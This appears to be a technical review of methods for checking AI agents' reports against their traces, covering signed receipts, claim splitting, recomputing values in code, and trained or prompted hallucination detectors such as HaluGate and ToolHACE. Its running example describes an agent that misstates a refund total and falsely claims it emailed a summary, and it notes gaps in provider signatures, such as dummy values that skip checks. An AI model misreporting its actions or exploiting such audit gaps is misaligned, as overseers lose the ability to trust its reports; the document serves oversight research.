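NabaOS receipts don't protect against a dishonest operator, who holds the key and can sign false receipts. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service receiving the call sign the receipt instead. If the refund agent calls an email service, the email service records what happened and signs the record with a key that neither the agent nor its operator has.

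In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the agent presents an authorization token that contains a public encryption key belonging to the agent's owner, the person or company it acts for. The service carries out or refuses the request, then writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, hashes of the input and output, and a status of "success", "error" or "denied". It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it and publishes it in a public append-only log. The owner later searches the log for receipts linked to the token. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one about 0.28.

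For the refund run, the email service would issue a receipt with the status "error". The operator could rewrite its own trace, but the receipt would still contradict the claim that the agent had emailed Dana. Because the receipt stores the input and output only as hashes, the owner would need a copy of the email from elsewhere to check its text.

Figuera considers suppression the most fundamental limitation. If an agent acts without calling any participating service, no receipt exists, and the owner cannot tell it apart from an agent that did nothing. This is a serious problem for anyone looking for hidden actions, but less so for detecting confabulation. If an agent falsely reports sending an email, the email should have left a receipt, so the missing receipt is evidence against the claim. That evidence is not conclusive, because the log's operator might return only some of the matching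 receipts. The owner can reduce this risk by downloading the whole log or by using several independent logs.

A service could also collude with the operator and sign a false receipt. The more immediate obstacle is that services have no reason to take part, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

### What model providers sign

Some model providers already sign parts of a run, though mostly for their own purposes. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the documentation of four providers as of May 22, 2026. Anthropic and Google signed some of their models' output. OpenAI checked that tool calls had the right structure and Amazon's Bedrock service kept logs, but neither signed individual calls.

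Anthropic signs the model's reasoning, which its API returns in encrypted form for the harness to send back with the next request. On recent models, the API also checks that the system prompt, tools and messages before that reasoning are unchanged. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the purpose is to stop people from extracting the reasoning to train other models. An outside auditor with a stored trace cannot run the check without Anthropic's API. The check also covers only what the harness sent, so a tool result that the harness altered before the model first saw it would pass.

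Google attaches signatures to tool calls, but its *Thought signatures* describes several gaps. When a model requests several tools at once, only the first call has a signature. The API requires signatures only for calls made since the user's latest message. Developers can also skip the check by entering one of two documented dummy values, for instance when they add a call that the model never made. These rules suit a mechanism for carrying the model's reasoning from one step to the next, but they make the signatures a poor audit record.

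OpenAI signs some web requests, and SeatGeek, a ticket marketplace, verifies those from ChatGPT Agent with a public key that OpenAI publishes. According to *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft internet standard, a valid signature shows that someone with a key published at a particular address signed the covered parts of the request. By default, these parts do not include the body, where the text of a message would be. Someone who intercepts a signed request may also be able to reuse it. The signature helps a website recognize the agent, but it does not give the agent's user a record of what the website returned.

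### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof of inference is a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input. A verifier can check it without repeating the computation or seeing the model's parameters. Such a proof would help a customer who suspects that a provider has substituted a cheaper model.

A proof that the model ran correctly would not help with the refund total. It would show that the model received rows adding up to $3,140 and wrote "$3,410", an incorrect total. A receipt contains evidence about the refunds but cannot show which model wrote the answer, as the proof can, so an operator could use both.

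Zero-knowledge proofs are also currently far too slow for most agents. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* reports that the zkAgent system takes minutes per query and that zkLLM is thousands of times slower than running the model normally. Ansari found no provider that offered such proofs.

### What a valid receipt leaves open

A receipt can be valid even when the claim attached to it is unsupported. Hu and colleagues altered valid receipts in nine ways, such as changing a hash, moving a quotation or reordering events, and their verifier rejected all 144 altered receipts. But when they attached unsupported claims worded to resemble the source passage, the verifier accepted all 16, because it counted a claim as supported if at least half of its words appeared in the passage. In a larger test on 384 pairs of claims and passages, this rule accepted 32% of the unsupported claims. A stricter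 rule that also checked for conflicts between claim and passage accepted 7%.

The tool can also be wrong. In the NabaOS benchmark, 98.7% of the claims labeled "Fully Verified" were correct, and most of the exceptions came from errors in the tool results themselves. The refund query would get a valid receipt even though it returned only 20 of October's 31 refunds. That receipt would still be valid after the agent misreported the total. To find the swapped digits, a checker has to extract "$3,410" from the answer and compare it with the sum of the rows.

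## Splitting an answer into claims and checking values by code

The trace supports one of the refund agent's five claims, contradicts three and has no evidence on the other. A single verdict on the whole answer would lose that detail, so the checker first splits the answer into claims. A language model usually does this because it requires reading ordinary prose. Code can then check many of the claims, especially those about numbers.

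### From sentences to claims

The method comes from fact-checking. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) splits a long answer into short "atomic" facts and checks each one separately. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) also rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone, then searches Google for evidence.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a procedure that also deals with ambiguous sentences. It takes a question and its answer and works as follows.

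1. Code splits the answer into sentences and attaches context to each, such as the preceding sentences and any headings.
2. A language model selects the checkable content. It drops sentences that have none, and cuts opinions out of sentences that mix them with facts.
3. The model looks for wording with more than one meaning. In "They will update the policy next year", the context has to show who "they" are, which policy and which year. If readers would probably not agree on an interpretation, Claimify sets the whole sentence aside.
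4. The model splits the remaining sentences into claims that make sense alone, and puts context that it has inferred in square brackets.

In the refund answer, these steps should turn "Most were for late deliveries" into "Most [of the October refunds over $100] were for late deliveries". If step 3 sets a sentence aside, the checker should list it as unchecked, because users may assume that a sentence without a flag has passed.

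Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with SAFE and two other methods, DnD and VeriScore, on answers from Microsoft Copilot. GPT-4o extracted the claims and did most of the grading.

| Method | Claims that follow from the source text | Checkable details covered | Claims whose verdict changed with full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 11.5% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 12.5% |
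| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 13.0% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 11.9% |

Almost all of VeriScore's claims were faithful to the source, but they left out nearly half of the checkable details, so a checker would miss any errors in those. DnD covered the most details, but about one in nine of its claims did not follow from the answer, so a checker could flag the agent for something it never wrote.

For the last column, Metropolitansky and Larson checked each claim twice against Google results, once as extracted and once with all the missing context restored. Even with Claimify, the two verdicts differed for about one claim in nine. The share may be lower for a checker that searches only one run's trace, because its searches would return fewer unrelated results.

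### How splitting can change a verdict

In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, John Smith speaks in favor of government regulations during a podcast about electric vehicles. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" leaves out electric vehicles, so a checker might call it false after finding that he opposes regulation in health care. The same can happen with the refund answer. If "20 refunds over $100" becomes "There were 20 refunds", the claim covers small refunds too, and another query in the same run might contradict it.

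Splitting too finely causes a different error. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that a sentence about a plastic bag ban in California can be reduced to "California exists". Similarly, suppose an agent says "I have emailed the summary to Dana", but the email never went out. A checker could split the sentence into four claims: there is a summary, the agent called the email tool, the recipient was Dana, and the email went out. The trace supports the first three, so a score based on the share of supported claims would be 75%.

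Splitting can also separate a value from the thing it describes. Suppose an answer swaps the amounts of two refunds, giving $120 for one customer and $140 for another. If the claims are "there was a refund of $120" and "there was a refund of $140", both pass because both amounts appear in the trace.

Splitting a claim into parts sometimes improves verification and sometimes harms it. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting real-world claims improved the final verdicts when each part had its own evidence and a reliable verdict. When the verdicts on the parts were noisy or the evidence matched the parts only loosely, splitting made no difference or made the results worse. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) reports lower accuracy when the parts were fragments that answered questions such as who, what and when. Splitting into complete statements instead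 recovered most of the loss on short claims. Too little splitting can also cause errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes compound statements that passed because the evidence supported part of them.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, found no criterion that guarantees splitting a claim will preserve its truth. A sensible precaution is to keep each value with its subject, period and conditions, and to store the original sentence next to the claim so that a reviewer can see what splitting removed.

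### Which check each claim needs

The checker has to sort claims by type before checking them, because different types need different checks. For example, searching the tool results for "$3,410" does little to verify a total, and adding up rows can't verify that an email was sent.

| Type of claim | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Copied value | "It is 25 °C in Paris." | Find the value in the tool result |
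| Computed value | "The refunds total $3,410." | Recompute it from the tool results |
| Entity | "The function is in `api.py`." | Find the name in a tool result |
| Absence | "There were no refunds in August." | Find a query that covered August and returned an empty result without an error |
| Interpretation | "Refunds are under control." | Ask a language model or a person |
| Action | "I have emailed the summary to Dana." | Find the call and its status |
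| Outside knowledge | "Paris is in France." | None in the trace; mark the claim as resting on other knowledge |

Three of the refund claims report computed values, because the query tool returned rows and the agent had to calculate the count, the total and the share of late deliveries. The comparison with September also reports a computed value, but one of its two inputs is missing. The claim about the email reports an action. NabaOS has the model classify its own claims by evidence, but using a separate program or model is safer, since a mislabeled claim gets the wrong check.

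*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that sorts the claims in answers about company accounts into six types, checks them and rewrites those that fail. Without the types, the share of unsupported claims rose from 3.6% to 7.2% on one set of questions and from 4.9% to 11.7% on another. Six types worked better than three, but ten were not significantly better than six. Sorting helped most with computed values, for which the system picks one of 47 formulas, finds the inputs in the tables and repeats the calculation.

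### Looking up and recomputing values

A program can check copied and computed values in six steps.

1. **Extract** the numbers, units, dates and names from the claim, along with words that affect their meaning, such as "about", "more than" and "most".
2. **Normalize** them, so that "$3,410" and "3.41 thousand dollars" become the same number in the same unit.
3. **Search** the user's request and the tool results as the model received them before it wrote the claim. Note the event and field of every match.
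4. **Recompute** the value if the claim calls for a count, total, difference or share. Choose the formula and the rows from the wording of the claim and the request.
5. **Compare** the two values, allowing for rounding.
6. **Return** a verdict and the event behind it.

For the refund query, the core of this is a few lines of Python:

```
rows = load("r1")                  # the 20 rows from event e3
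total = sum(r["amount"] for r in rows)
late = [r for r in rows if r["reason"] == "late delivery"]

len(rows) == 20                    # claim 1: True
total == 3410                      # claim 2: False, total is 3140
len(late) > len(rows) / 2          # claim 4: False, 7 is less than 10
```

With the other two claims added, the full output would be:

| Claim | What the program finds | Verdict | Event |
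|---|---|---|---|
| There were 20 refunds. | 20 rows | Supported | e3 |
| They total $3,410. | The rows sum to $3,140 | Contradicted | e3 |
| That is more than in September. | The only query covers October | Without evidence | e3 |
| Most were for late deliveries. | 7 of 20 rows, or 35% | Contradicted | e3 |
| The agent has emailed the summary to Dana. | The email call returned an error | Contradicted | e5 |

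Returning the event lets a reviewer confirm each verdict in seconds. Returning the computed value also helps, because a reviewer who sees both $3,410 and $3,140 will probably recognize that two digits were swapped. Swapping neighboring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine, in this case 270.

The program should label a claim "contradicted" only when it finds relevant data that conflicts with the claim. If it finds no relevant data, it should label the claim "without evidence".

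The check on "most" depends on reading the word as "more than half". Even if late delivery was the most common single reason, that would not be enough to make the agent's sentence true. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a real agent made the same mistake. The agent calculated that 43.3% of Apple's lease obligations fell due after more than five years and called this the majority.

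Searching the trace works best on a number with no source. *Grid-Mind* (2026), for example, describes an agent that assesses new connections to a power grid. When asked how much capacity one point on the grid could take, the model DeepSeek-R1 answered "approximately 127 MW" without running the simulator. The verified limit was 3.9 MW. A search of that run would find no simulator result for the figure.

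#### Reading the values

Most of the difficulty is in the first two steps. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test of voice agents, compared code with a language model on the same 744 checks. Where they disagreed, the model was right in 7 cases and the code in 8. All the code's errors came from parsing speech. The model's errors included missed evidence and inconsistent verdicts.

Units can be hard to recover because they often do not appear next to the number. In the United States, large investment managers report their holdings on Form 13F. Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) note in *NumTrace* that the values on this form are in thousands of dollars if the manager filed before January 3, 2023, and in dollars after that. A program that ignores the filing date can be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

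A language model can help read the evidence if code limits what it can invent. In FinVerify, the model records a word-for-word quotation for each number, along with the number's period, unit and company. Code then discards any quotation that does not appear in the evidence or does not contain the number. Microsoft's VeriTrail, which checks multi-step runs using claims from Claimify, has the model choose evidence by sentence number and discards any sentence number that the program did not assign. Both safeguards exclude invented evidence, but neither catches a genuine quotation recorded with the wrong year.

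#### How close is close enough

Most readers would accept "about $3,100" for a total of $3,140, but exact comparison would reject it. Guo and colleagues allow a computed value to be off by 0.5%, which is $15.70 on the refund total, so "$3,150" would pass. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) allows an error of half a unit in the last digit that the source reports. For a total in whole dollars that is 50 cents, so "$3,150" would fail. Both rules reject "$3,410".

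*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) lets each application choose exact, rounded or approximate matching. Approximate matching requires a word such as "about" in the answer, so a model cannot present a loose figure as a precise one. The rounding rule is flawed because it rounds both the answer's figure and the source's before comparing them. If the true growth rate is 5.7% and the application allows rounding to whole numbers, the rule correctly accepts "6%" but also accepts "6.4%", which rounds to 6 too. Rounding only the source's figure, to as many digits as the answer gives, avoids this.

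Approximate wording also caused errors in FinGround, where words such as "approximately" and "roughly" accounted for 52% of the trained classifier's false alarms. The classifier's detection rate fell to 71.4% when a wrong value was within 5% of the true one.

### AgentLTL's grounding rule

AgentLTL, the framework from Elkoussy and Perez's study of code questions, is a language for writing rules about traces. It is based on linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators such as "always" and "eventually". One rule might require that a citation eventually follows every search. A program checks each rule against the recorded calls and scores the run by the weighted share of rules it satisfied.

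The rule for grounding is:

∀e ∈ ent(a), e ∈ out(τ)

Here *a* is the final answer and *τ* is the trace. The rule holds if every entity *e* in the answer also appears among the entities in the tool outputs. The program finds the answer's entities with text patterns for file paths, function signatures and identifiers. The paper's main text also counts numbers as entities, but its implementation appendix does not. Only files the agent opened count as evidence, so a path it saw only in a folder listing fails the check. The program skips about 60 common names, such as `import` and `json`, so that ordinary words don't trigger the check.

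In one run, an agent had to find the function `print_progress` in the plotting library matplotlib. It listed three folders, opened no files and answered `lib/matplotlib/__init__.py`. The rule rejected this answer, and the answer was in fact wrong. Another answer failed with 53 of its 76 entities matched. A list of the 23 missing entities would be more useful to a reviewer than the single verdict.

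Refusals, which pass the rule automatically, can make up most of the grounded answers. When Elkoussy and Perez told models to refuse unless they could answer from files they had read, refusals accounted for 91.7% of the grounded answers from Qwen3.5-397B and 71.4% of those from Gemma-4-31B. A checker should count refusals separately.

The rule and a language model that judged the same traces agreed on 77.6% of them. Both rejected most answers, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

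AgentLTL did well at a different task, enforcing rules about the order and arguments of calls. In tests with simple arithmetic tools, the harness blocked each call that broke a rule and warned the model. This raised the scores of five of the seven models, in one case from 0.79 to 0.96, and slightly lowered those of the other two. Elkoussy and Perez also used the score as a training reward for a small model, whose share of correct answers rose from 13% to 57%. These experiments did not test grounding.

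### Paraphrases and derived values

Even if a rule like AgentLTL's included numbers, it would still check the refund answer poorly. It would flag "$3,410", which appears in no tool result, but it would also flag the correct total, "$3,140", because the tool returned only the individual amounts. "Most were for late deliveries" would pass if the program looked only for names and numbers. "Dana" would fail because the name comes from the user's request, which the rule does not search.

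Recomputation can check values such as totals, counts, differences and unit conversions, as long as the program can identify which calculation the sentence describes. If an agent writes that refunds "cost about as much as a week of deliveries", there is no obvious formula to run, and a language model or a person has to check the claim.

Code can raise false alarms when an answer paraphrases the tool's output. Simple rules can match "twenty" to 20 and "late deliveries" to "late delivery", but categories are harder. Suppose another five rows had given "carrier delay" as the reason. A person might reasonably count those as late deliveries, which would make 12 of 20, and "most" would be right. Code that matches the exact phrase would still find 7.

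Such errors in the checker can look like errors in the agent. Zhu and colleagues first tried their scoring program on answers from Claude Opus 5.5 and found 18 kinds of mistakes in the program, including trouble with dates written as free text. After they fixed these, the share of claims in the same answers that passed one of their main checks rose from 70.8% to 93.8%. Anyone who builds a checker should test it on answers with known errors before using its flags to judge a model.

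### The right number for the wrong thing

Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra how many shares of the game company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group held at the end of 2022, and it answered 256. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares, and 256 was the holding of one firm in the group. Because 256 appeared in a filing, a check that only searched for the value would accept the wrong answer.

NumTrace, their benchmark of 540 questions about company filings, checks these two matters separately. The first check tests whether the digits and arithmetic match the source. The second tests whether the number belongs to the company, quantity, period, unit and group that the answer gives. Across the three agents they tested, 95% to 99% of claims passed the first check, but 5% to 15% of claims passed it and failed the second. For questions about groups of related investment managers, about 91% of claims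 passed the first check, but fewer than half passed both.

These figures include some errors other than mislabeled numbers, such as correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. NumTrace also relies on reference answers that the researchers prepared in advance. Someone checking a live agent has no such answers, but the trace contains some of the same information. In the refund run, the query's arguments show that the rows are for October and amounts over $100. If the agent had also queried September and then reported September's total as October's, a plain search would find the number in the trace, but a program that compared the claim's month with the query's arguments would catch the error.

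Guan and colleagues had a language model classify 190 incorrect runs of financial agents by the earliest cause of the error. The model attributed 145 of them (76%) to missing, wrong or unsupported evidence and only 2 to errors of arithmetic, sign or accounting. No person reviewed the labels, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the gap is wide. A checker that only repeated the agents' calculations would have missed most of these errors.

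FinVerify therefore also checks periods, units, sources and definitions, all without reference answers. On 357 agent answers, it accepted 21 of the 190 wrong ones, while a language model judge accepted 120. But it accepted only 69 of the 167 correct answers, and rejected or gave no verdict on the rest. The comparison also favors FinVerify, because it could read financial tables that the judge could not, and because its designers derived the checks from the same 190 errors.

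### Chance matches

An invented number can match something in the trace by accident. A long trace full of dates, amounts, identifiers and page numbers might easily contain 60 of the 90 two-digit numbers. If a model invents a two-digit number at random, a search of that trace has a two in three chance of finding a match, so it would catch only one such number in three.

Longer numbers match by chance less often. There are 900 three-digit numbers, so if a trace contains 60 of them, an invented one has a 1 in 15 chance of matching. With 60 four-digit numbers, the chance is 1 in 150. Allowing a tolerance raises these chances. If the program accepts a three-digit number that is off by one, each value in the trace can match three numbers, and the chance rises to as much as 1 in 5.

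The true rate of accidental matches could be higher because real models do not invent all numbers with equal probability. They probably favor round and plausible values, which are also common in tool results. An operator can estimate the rate by checking answers against traces from unrelated runs, where nearly every match is an accident.

The same thing happens with names. In Elkoussy and Perez's study, some agents opened a file, such as matplotlib's main `__init__.py`, and then wrongly gave it as the location of a function. The answer passed the check because reading the file had put its path in the trace.

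The best remedy is to compare each claim only with the relevant fields in the trace. For a claim about the number of refunds, the code should check counts from the refund query, not days of the month or parts of order numbers. If only 3 of the 90 two-digit numbers appear in the relevant fields, the chance of an accidental match falls from two in three to one in 30.

Recomputation can also produce accidental matches if the program tries different calculations until one fits. The 20 refund amounts can form 1,048,575 different groups of one or more rows. No group totals more than $3,140, so if the amounts are in whole dollars, there are on average more than 300 groups for each possible total. Almost any invented total in the middle of that range would equal the sum of some group. The program therefore has to choose the rows and the formula before it reads the agent's figure.

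Hall and colleagues built VeriFin on this principle. It takes the formula from the question, the company's filing or a list of standard definitions, never from the answer. It then retrieves the inputs from the filed data and uses Z3, a program that tests whether a set of equations can all hold at once, to compare the result with the agent's figure. If VeriFin cannot establish the formula or an input, it gives no verdict.

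In tests on three sets of questions with answers from six models, VeriFin accepted no answer known to be wrong, but it rejected some correct ones. On 600 questions about company filings, it accepted 560 correct answers from GPT-5.5 and rejected 37. For the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B, it accepted 35 correct answers and rejected 73. Some of these rejections came from mistakes in setting up the check, as when VeriFin compared a correct figure for the 2025 financial year with data for 2026.

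## Judging support with language models and trained detectors

Code can add up refunds, but it cannot determine whether "carrier delay" counts as a late delivery or whether 20 refunds fit the claim that "refunds are under control". To check such claims, the verifier has to compare the meaning of the claim with that of the tool result. Some verifiers are small models trained only for this task, and others are general language models given written instructions.

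### How the verifiers work

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the first supports the second, contradicts it, or does neither. If the first text is the tool result and the second is the claim, these outcomes correspond to the verdicts "supported", "contradicted" and "without evidence". For example, if the tool returns 25 °C for Paris, the model should label "It is warm in Paris" as supported, "It is freezing in Paris" as contradicted, and "It will rain tomorrow" as without evidence.

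A token classifier takes the tool result, the user's question and the whole answer, and labels each token of the answer (a word or part of a word) as supported or unsupported. Software then joins neighboring unsupported tokens into passages. This method doesn't require splitting the answer into claims first, but it can't flag omissions because it only labels text that is in the answer.

A prompted language model, or judge, receives instructions, the evidence, and either one claim or the whole answer. It writes a verdict and can add a quotation or an explanation. Developers can also fine-tune a small language model to list the unsupported passages. This model has some of a judge's flexibility and costs less.

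The times and prices in this table come from vLLM, an open-source project for running language models.

| Verifier | Output | Cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | Supports, contradicts or neither | About 18 ms | Totals and other values that need a calculation |
| Token classifier | Unsupported passages | About 45 ms | Passages that are too long or too short; omissions |
| Fine-tuned small language model | Unsupported passages, often with the type of error | More than a token classifier | Languages and errors unlike its training data |
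| Prompted judge | A verdict, with reasons if requested | 0.5 to 5 seconds; $0.01 to $0.03 per request with GPT-4 | Flags on sound text; verdicts that change with the prompt |

### HaluGate

In December 2025, vLLM introduced HaluGate, a pipeline that checks a model's answers against tool results. In its example, a user asks when the Eiffel Tower was built. The tool returns the years 1887–1889 and a height of 330 meters, but the model answers that the tower dates from 1950 and is 500 meters tall. HaluGate checks the answer as follows.

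1. A small classifier decides whether the user's request asks for facts. If it asks for a poem, say, HaluGate skips the remaining steps.
2. Code collects the tool results, the question and the answer.
3. A token classifier flags every token that it rates at least 80% likely to be unsupported. Here it flags "1950" and "500 meters".
4. An entailment model compares each flagged passage with the tool results. It labels a passage as an error if the two conflict and as unverifiable if the tool results neither support nor contradict it. If they support the passage, HaluGate drops the flag.
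5. HaluGate attaches the findings to the response or, if the operator prefers, blocks the answer.

The full check typically takes 76 milliseconds, though the time grows with the length of the tool results.

On its own, the token classifier misses nearly half of the errors, and about a third of its flags are wrong. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of detection rate and precision (the share of flags that are right), is 59%. The entailment model can remove wrong flags, but it checks only the passages that the classifier flagged, so the whole pipeline also misses nearly half of the errors. vLLM reports no combined score.

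The first step can cause misses too. HaluGate classifies debugging requests as not needing a check, so it would miss it if a coding agent misreported a test result. Even a correct total may not appear in the tool result, so a checker should leave totals to code.

### How ToolHACE was built

*ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on answers that a model writes after a tool returns a result. The dataset has 48,741 examples in five classes, with 11,606 of the examples used for testing. The examples in this table are adapted to the refund agent.

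| Class | Meaning | Example | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The answer follows the tool result and covers the request | "There were 20 refunds, totalling $3,140." | 5,252 |
| Answer mismatch | The answer contradicts a value in the tool result | "There were 25 refunds." | 1,196 |
| Overgeneration | The answer adds something the tool result does not support | "Refunds usually rise in the fall." | 2,316 |
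| Missing tool | The answer refers to an action that no available tool can perform | "I can also book a courier for the returns." | 1,521 |
| Undergeneration | The answer omits something the user needed | The answer gives the count but no total | 1,321 |

Ivanov and colleagues started from ToolACE, a collection of 11,300 conversations with tools. They kept its correct answers as examples of the first class, and created errors by editing either the answer or the tool result. In one conversation about converting a color, the tool returns red 184, green 147 and blue 115, and the answer repeats these values. If an editing program changes the values in the tool result, the same answer contradicts its evidence. If the program deletes red and blue instead, the answer contains two unsupported values. As in other fault injection, the locations of the errors are known from the edits.

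For the other classes, a language model added an unsupported remark, offered an action that no tool could perform, or wrote an answer that left out something relevant. The researchers also collected 9,163 unedited answers from four small models.

Three language models then reviewed the test examples, and the researchers kept those that at least two accepted. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B could therefore approve an example without the third model, although both come from OpenAI and GPT-OSS-120B had made many of the edits. The vote reportedly removed 9.4% of the examples, but the three models rejected only 0.3%, 3.2% and 4%, so it could have removed at most 3.5%.

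The human check is more reassuring. Ten people each reviewed 50 examples and agreed with 97% of the labels for correct answers and omissions, 96% for mismatches, 93% for additions and 90% for missing tools. Most disagreements were about borderline cases, such as whether a polite offer of further help counts as an unsupported addition.

#### Surface shortcuts

In an early version of the data, 99% of the answers in the missing tool class ended with a sentence that began "Would you like...". A detector could have found nearly all of them by searching for those words, without reading the tool result. Ivanov and colleagues reworded these endings. They also added similar endings to correct answers, along with a tool that could carry out the offer, so that the wording alone no longer revealed the class.

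A detector could identify two other classes by their length, because answers with additions were long and answers with omissions were short. The researchers made correct counterparts for these answers by keeping the text identical and changing the tool result or the request so that the answer was right. A detector then has to compare the answer with its evidence to tell the two apart.

In the test, the prompted models still receive one clue, an instruction to check the last sentence first because an unsupported offer is almost always there. That is true of this dataset, but an operator checking real answers does not have this information.

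### Passage scores and answer scores

Ivanov and colleagues gave each detector two scores. The passage score measures whether it marked the right words, and the answer score measures whether it identified answers containing errors. Several of the detectors were trained on RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on documents and tables, with unsupported words marked by people. All figures are average F1 scores in percent, and omissions have a separate score.

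| Detector | Training data | Passage score | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi 2.6 | None | 65.5–67.8 | 64.5–65.9 |
| The same models with five worked examples in the prompt | None | 63.6–67.2 | 55.3–63.8 |
| ModernBERT token classifiers | RAGTruth | 32.5–44.2 | 58.3–60.3 |
| Small Qwen3.5 language models | RAGTruth | 36.1–44.3 | 67.5–72.0 |
| ModernBERT token classifiers | ToolHACE | 64.7–65.5 | 93.6–94.6 |
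| Small Qwen3.5 language models | ToolHACE | 76.1–79.0 | 93.4–95.4 |

Detectors trained on RAGTruth did poorly at marking passages in answers about tool results. The prompted models did much better without any training for the task. The best detector was a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on ToolHACE itself.

The token classifiers trained on ToolHACE recognized faulty answers very well but were no better than the prompted models at marking passages. Part of the reason is that a marked passage counts only if its overlap with the true one is at least 75% of the text that the two cover together. If the error is "$3,410" (6 characters) and the detector marks "totalling $3,410" (16 characters), the overlap is 38% and the detector gets no credit, although a reviewer would find the error immediately. This rule penalizes short passages most, such as single wrong values. The larger token classifier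 scored 59% on mismatches, compared with 71% on missing tools, where the faulty passage is often a whole sentence.

The passage score also ignores false alarms on correct answers, because it covers only faulty answers whose type of error the detector identified. The answer score counts these false alarms, which lower the prompted models' scores. GPT-4o had an F1 score of 76% for recognizing correct answers, compared with 98% for the best trained model. Its scores for each class suggest that it flagged roughly a third of the correct answers. Judged by passage scores alone, GPT-4o and a trained token classifier would seem equally good.

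The trained models were trained on the same kinds of edits used in the test, so their scores on real answers would probably be lower. On a Russian version of the test, the best model's answer score fell from 95.4% to 46.6%.

In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap between trained and prompted detectors. They inserted errors into answers about the output of developers' tools, such as test reports and file searches. A fine-tuned Qwen model with 2 billion parameters reached a passage F1 of 72%, a token classifier reached 59%, and a much larger prompted model, GPT-OSS-120B, reached 33%. GPT-OSS-120B scored 60% to 67% on papers and web pages, so it seems to have had particular trouble with tool output. These scores are based on character overlap and are not directly comparable with those from ToolHACE.

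Prompted judges did even worse on answers that contained new code. They often flagged correct code as unsupported because it was not in the evidence, even though the user had asked for new code. Only about 13% of the text they marked was faulty.

The same test shows that F1 can be misleading. MiniCheck-7B, a model that checks whole answers, caught all the faulty answers with a precision of 50%. Half of the answers were faulty, so it must have flagged nearly every answer. Its F1 was still 67%, higher than Lynx-8B's, although Lynx-8B was slightly more selective. An operator should therefore ask for the false alarm rate as well.

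### Omissions and missing evidence

An omission leaves no faulty passage to mark, so a verifier has to work out what the user needed and check whether it is in the tool result but missing from the answer. The verifier also has to ignore details that a good answer would leave out. Omitting the weather station's coordinates is fine if the user asked for the temperature, but omitting half of the events is an error if the user asked to "list all events".

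The prompted models in ToolHACE had F1 scores between 38% and 58% on omissions. The Qwen models trained on RAGTruth scored only 7% and 13%, while those trained on ToolHACE scored 90% and 93%. Models can therefore learn to detect omissions, at least when the test resembles the training data.

Omissions made up 33% of the errors that Ivanov and colleagues identified in unedited answers from small models, more than any other type. An operator who relies on a token classifier would miss every omission. The exact share is uncertain because language models labeled the answers and received at most 2,500 characters of each tool result.

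The prompt strongly affects whether a judge finds omissions. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested judges on flawed chains of reasoning. With a generic prompt, they caught 31% of the omissions. When the prompt listed the possible types of error, they caught 79%, with the same false alarm rate of 20%. A prompt focused on omissions raised detection to 90%, but also raised the false alarm rate to 50%. Small omissions are especially difficult. *C2-Faith* (2026) deleted steps from chains of reasoning. When the deletions were small, the scores of one judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, were almost unrelated to how much was missing.

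Judges have similar trouble with claims that the trace neither supports nor contradicts. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) asked seven language models whether court decisions supported particular claims. The models recognized contradictions fairly reliably but erred more often when the decision did not mention the matter. A verifier that makes this mistake on the refund run would accept "more than in September", because the tool result is about refunds and doesn't conflict with the claim.

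### Judging whole runs and single requirements

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models as detectors of several kinds of confabulation in English and Chinese. Its benchmark, HaluCheck, contains encyclopedia-style texts with wrong names, altered numbers or invented details, as well as descriptions of things that do not exist. It also contains agent runs in which the researchers changed one step so that the agent plans from an unsupported assumption, uses the wrong tool or argument, or misreads a tool result, such as reporting an author's ID as 8 when the tool returned 5.

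Each answer could be "hallucinated", "not hallucinated" or "uncertain", with half credit for "uncertain". Half of the items were faulty, so guessing would score about 50%. On texts about real subjects, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached about 85% in English and 84% in Chinese. The agent runs were harder, even though each run contained all the relevant evidence. The best scores there were 72.4% in English, from GPT-5.4, and 64.6% in Chinese, from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models almost never answered "uncertain", even when they were often wrong.

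On average, the models caught 84% of misread tool results, 82% of errors in tool use and 73% of planning errors. These rates are higher than the overall accuracy because the models also flagged many sound runs. Two models never answered "uncertain" on the Chinese runs and scored exactly 50%, the score a model would get by flagging every run.

Some labels were wrong, but too few to explain these results. In a manual check, 84% of the inserted errors in the Chinese agent runs were valid, so a perfect detector would still have scored about 92%.

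It is less clear whether the results apply to errors that agents make on their own. Qiu and colleagues also tested the 14 models on 693 English runs with natural errors. The models' detection rates on the two tests correlated strongly (0.87), but their accuracies correlated only weakly (0.17). A model that does well on HaluCheck may therefore still raise many false alarms on real runs.

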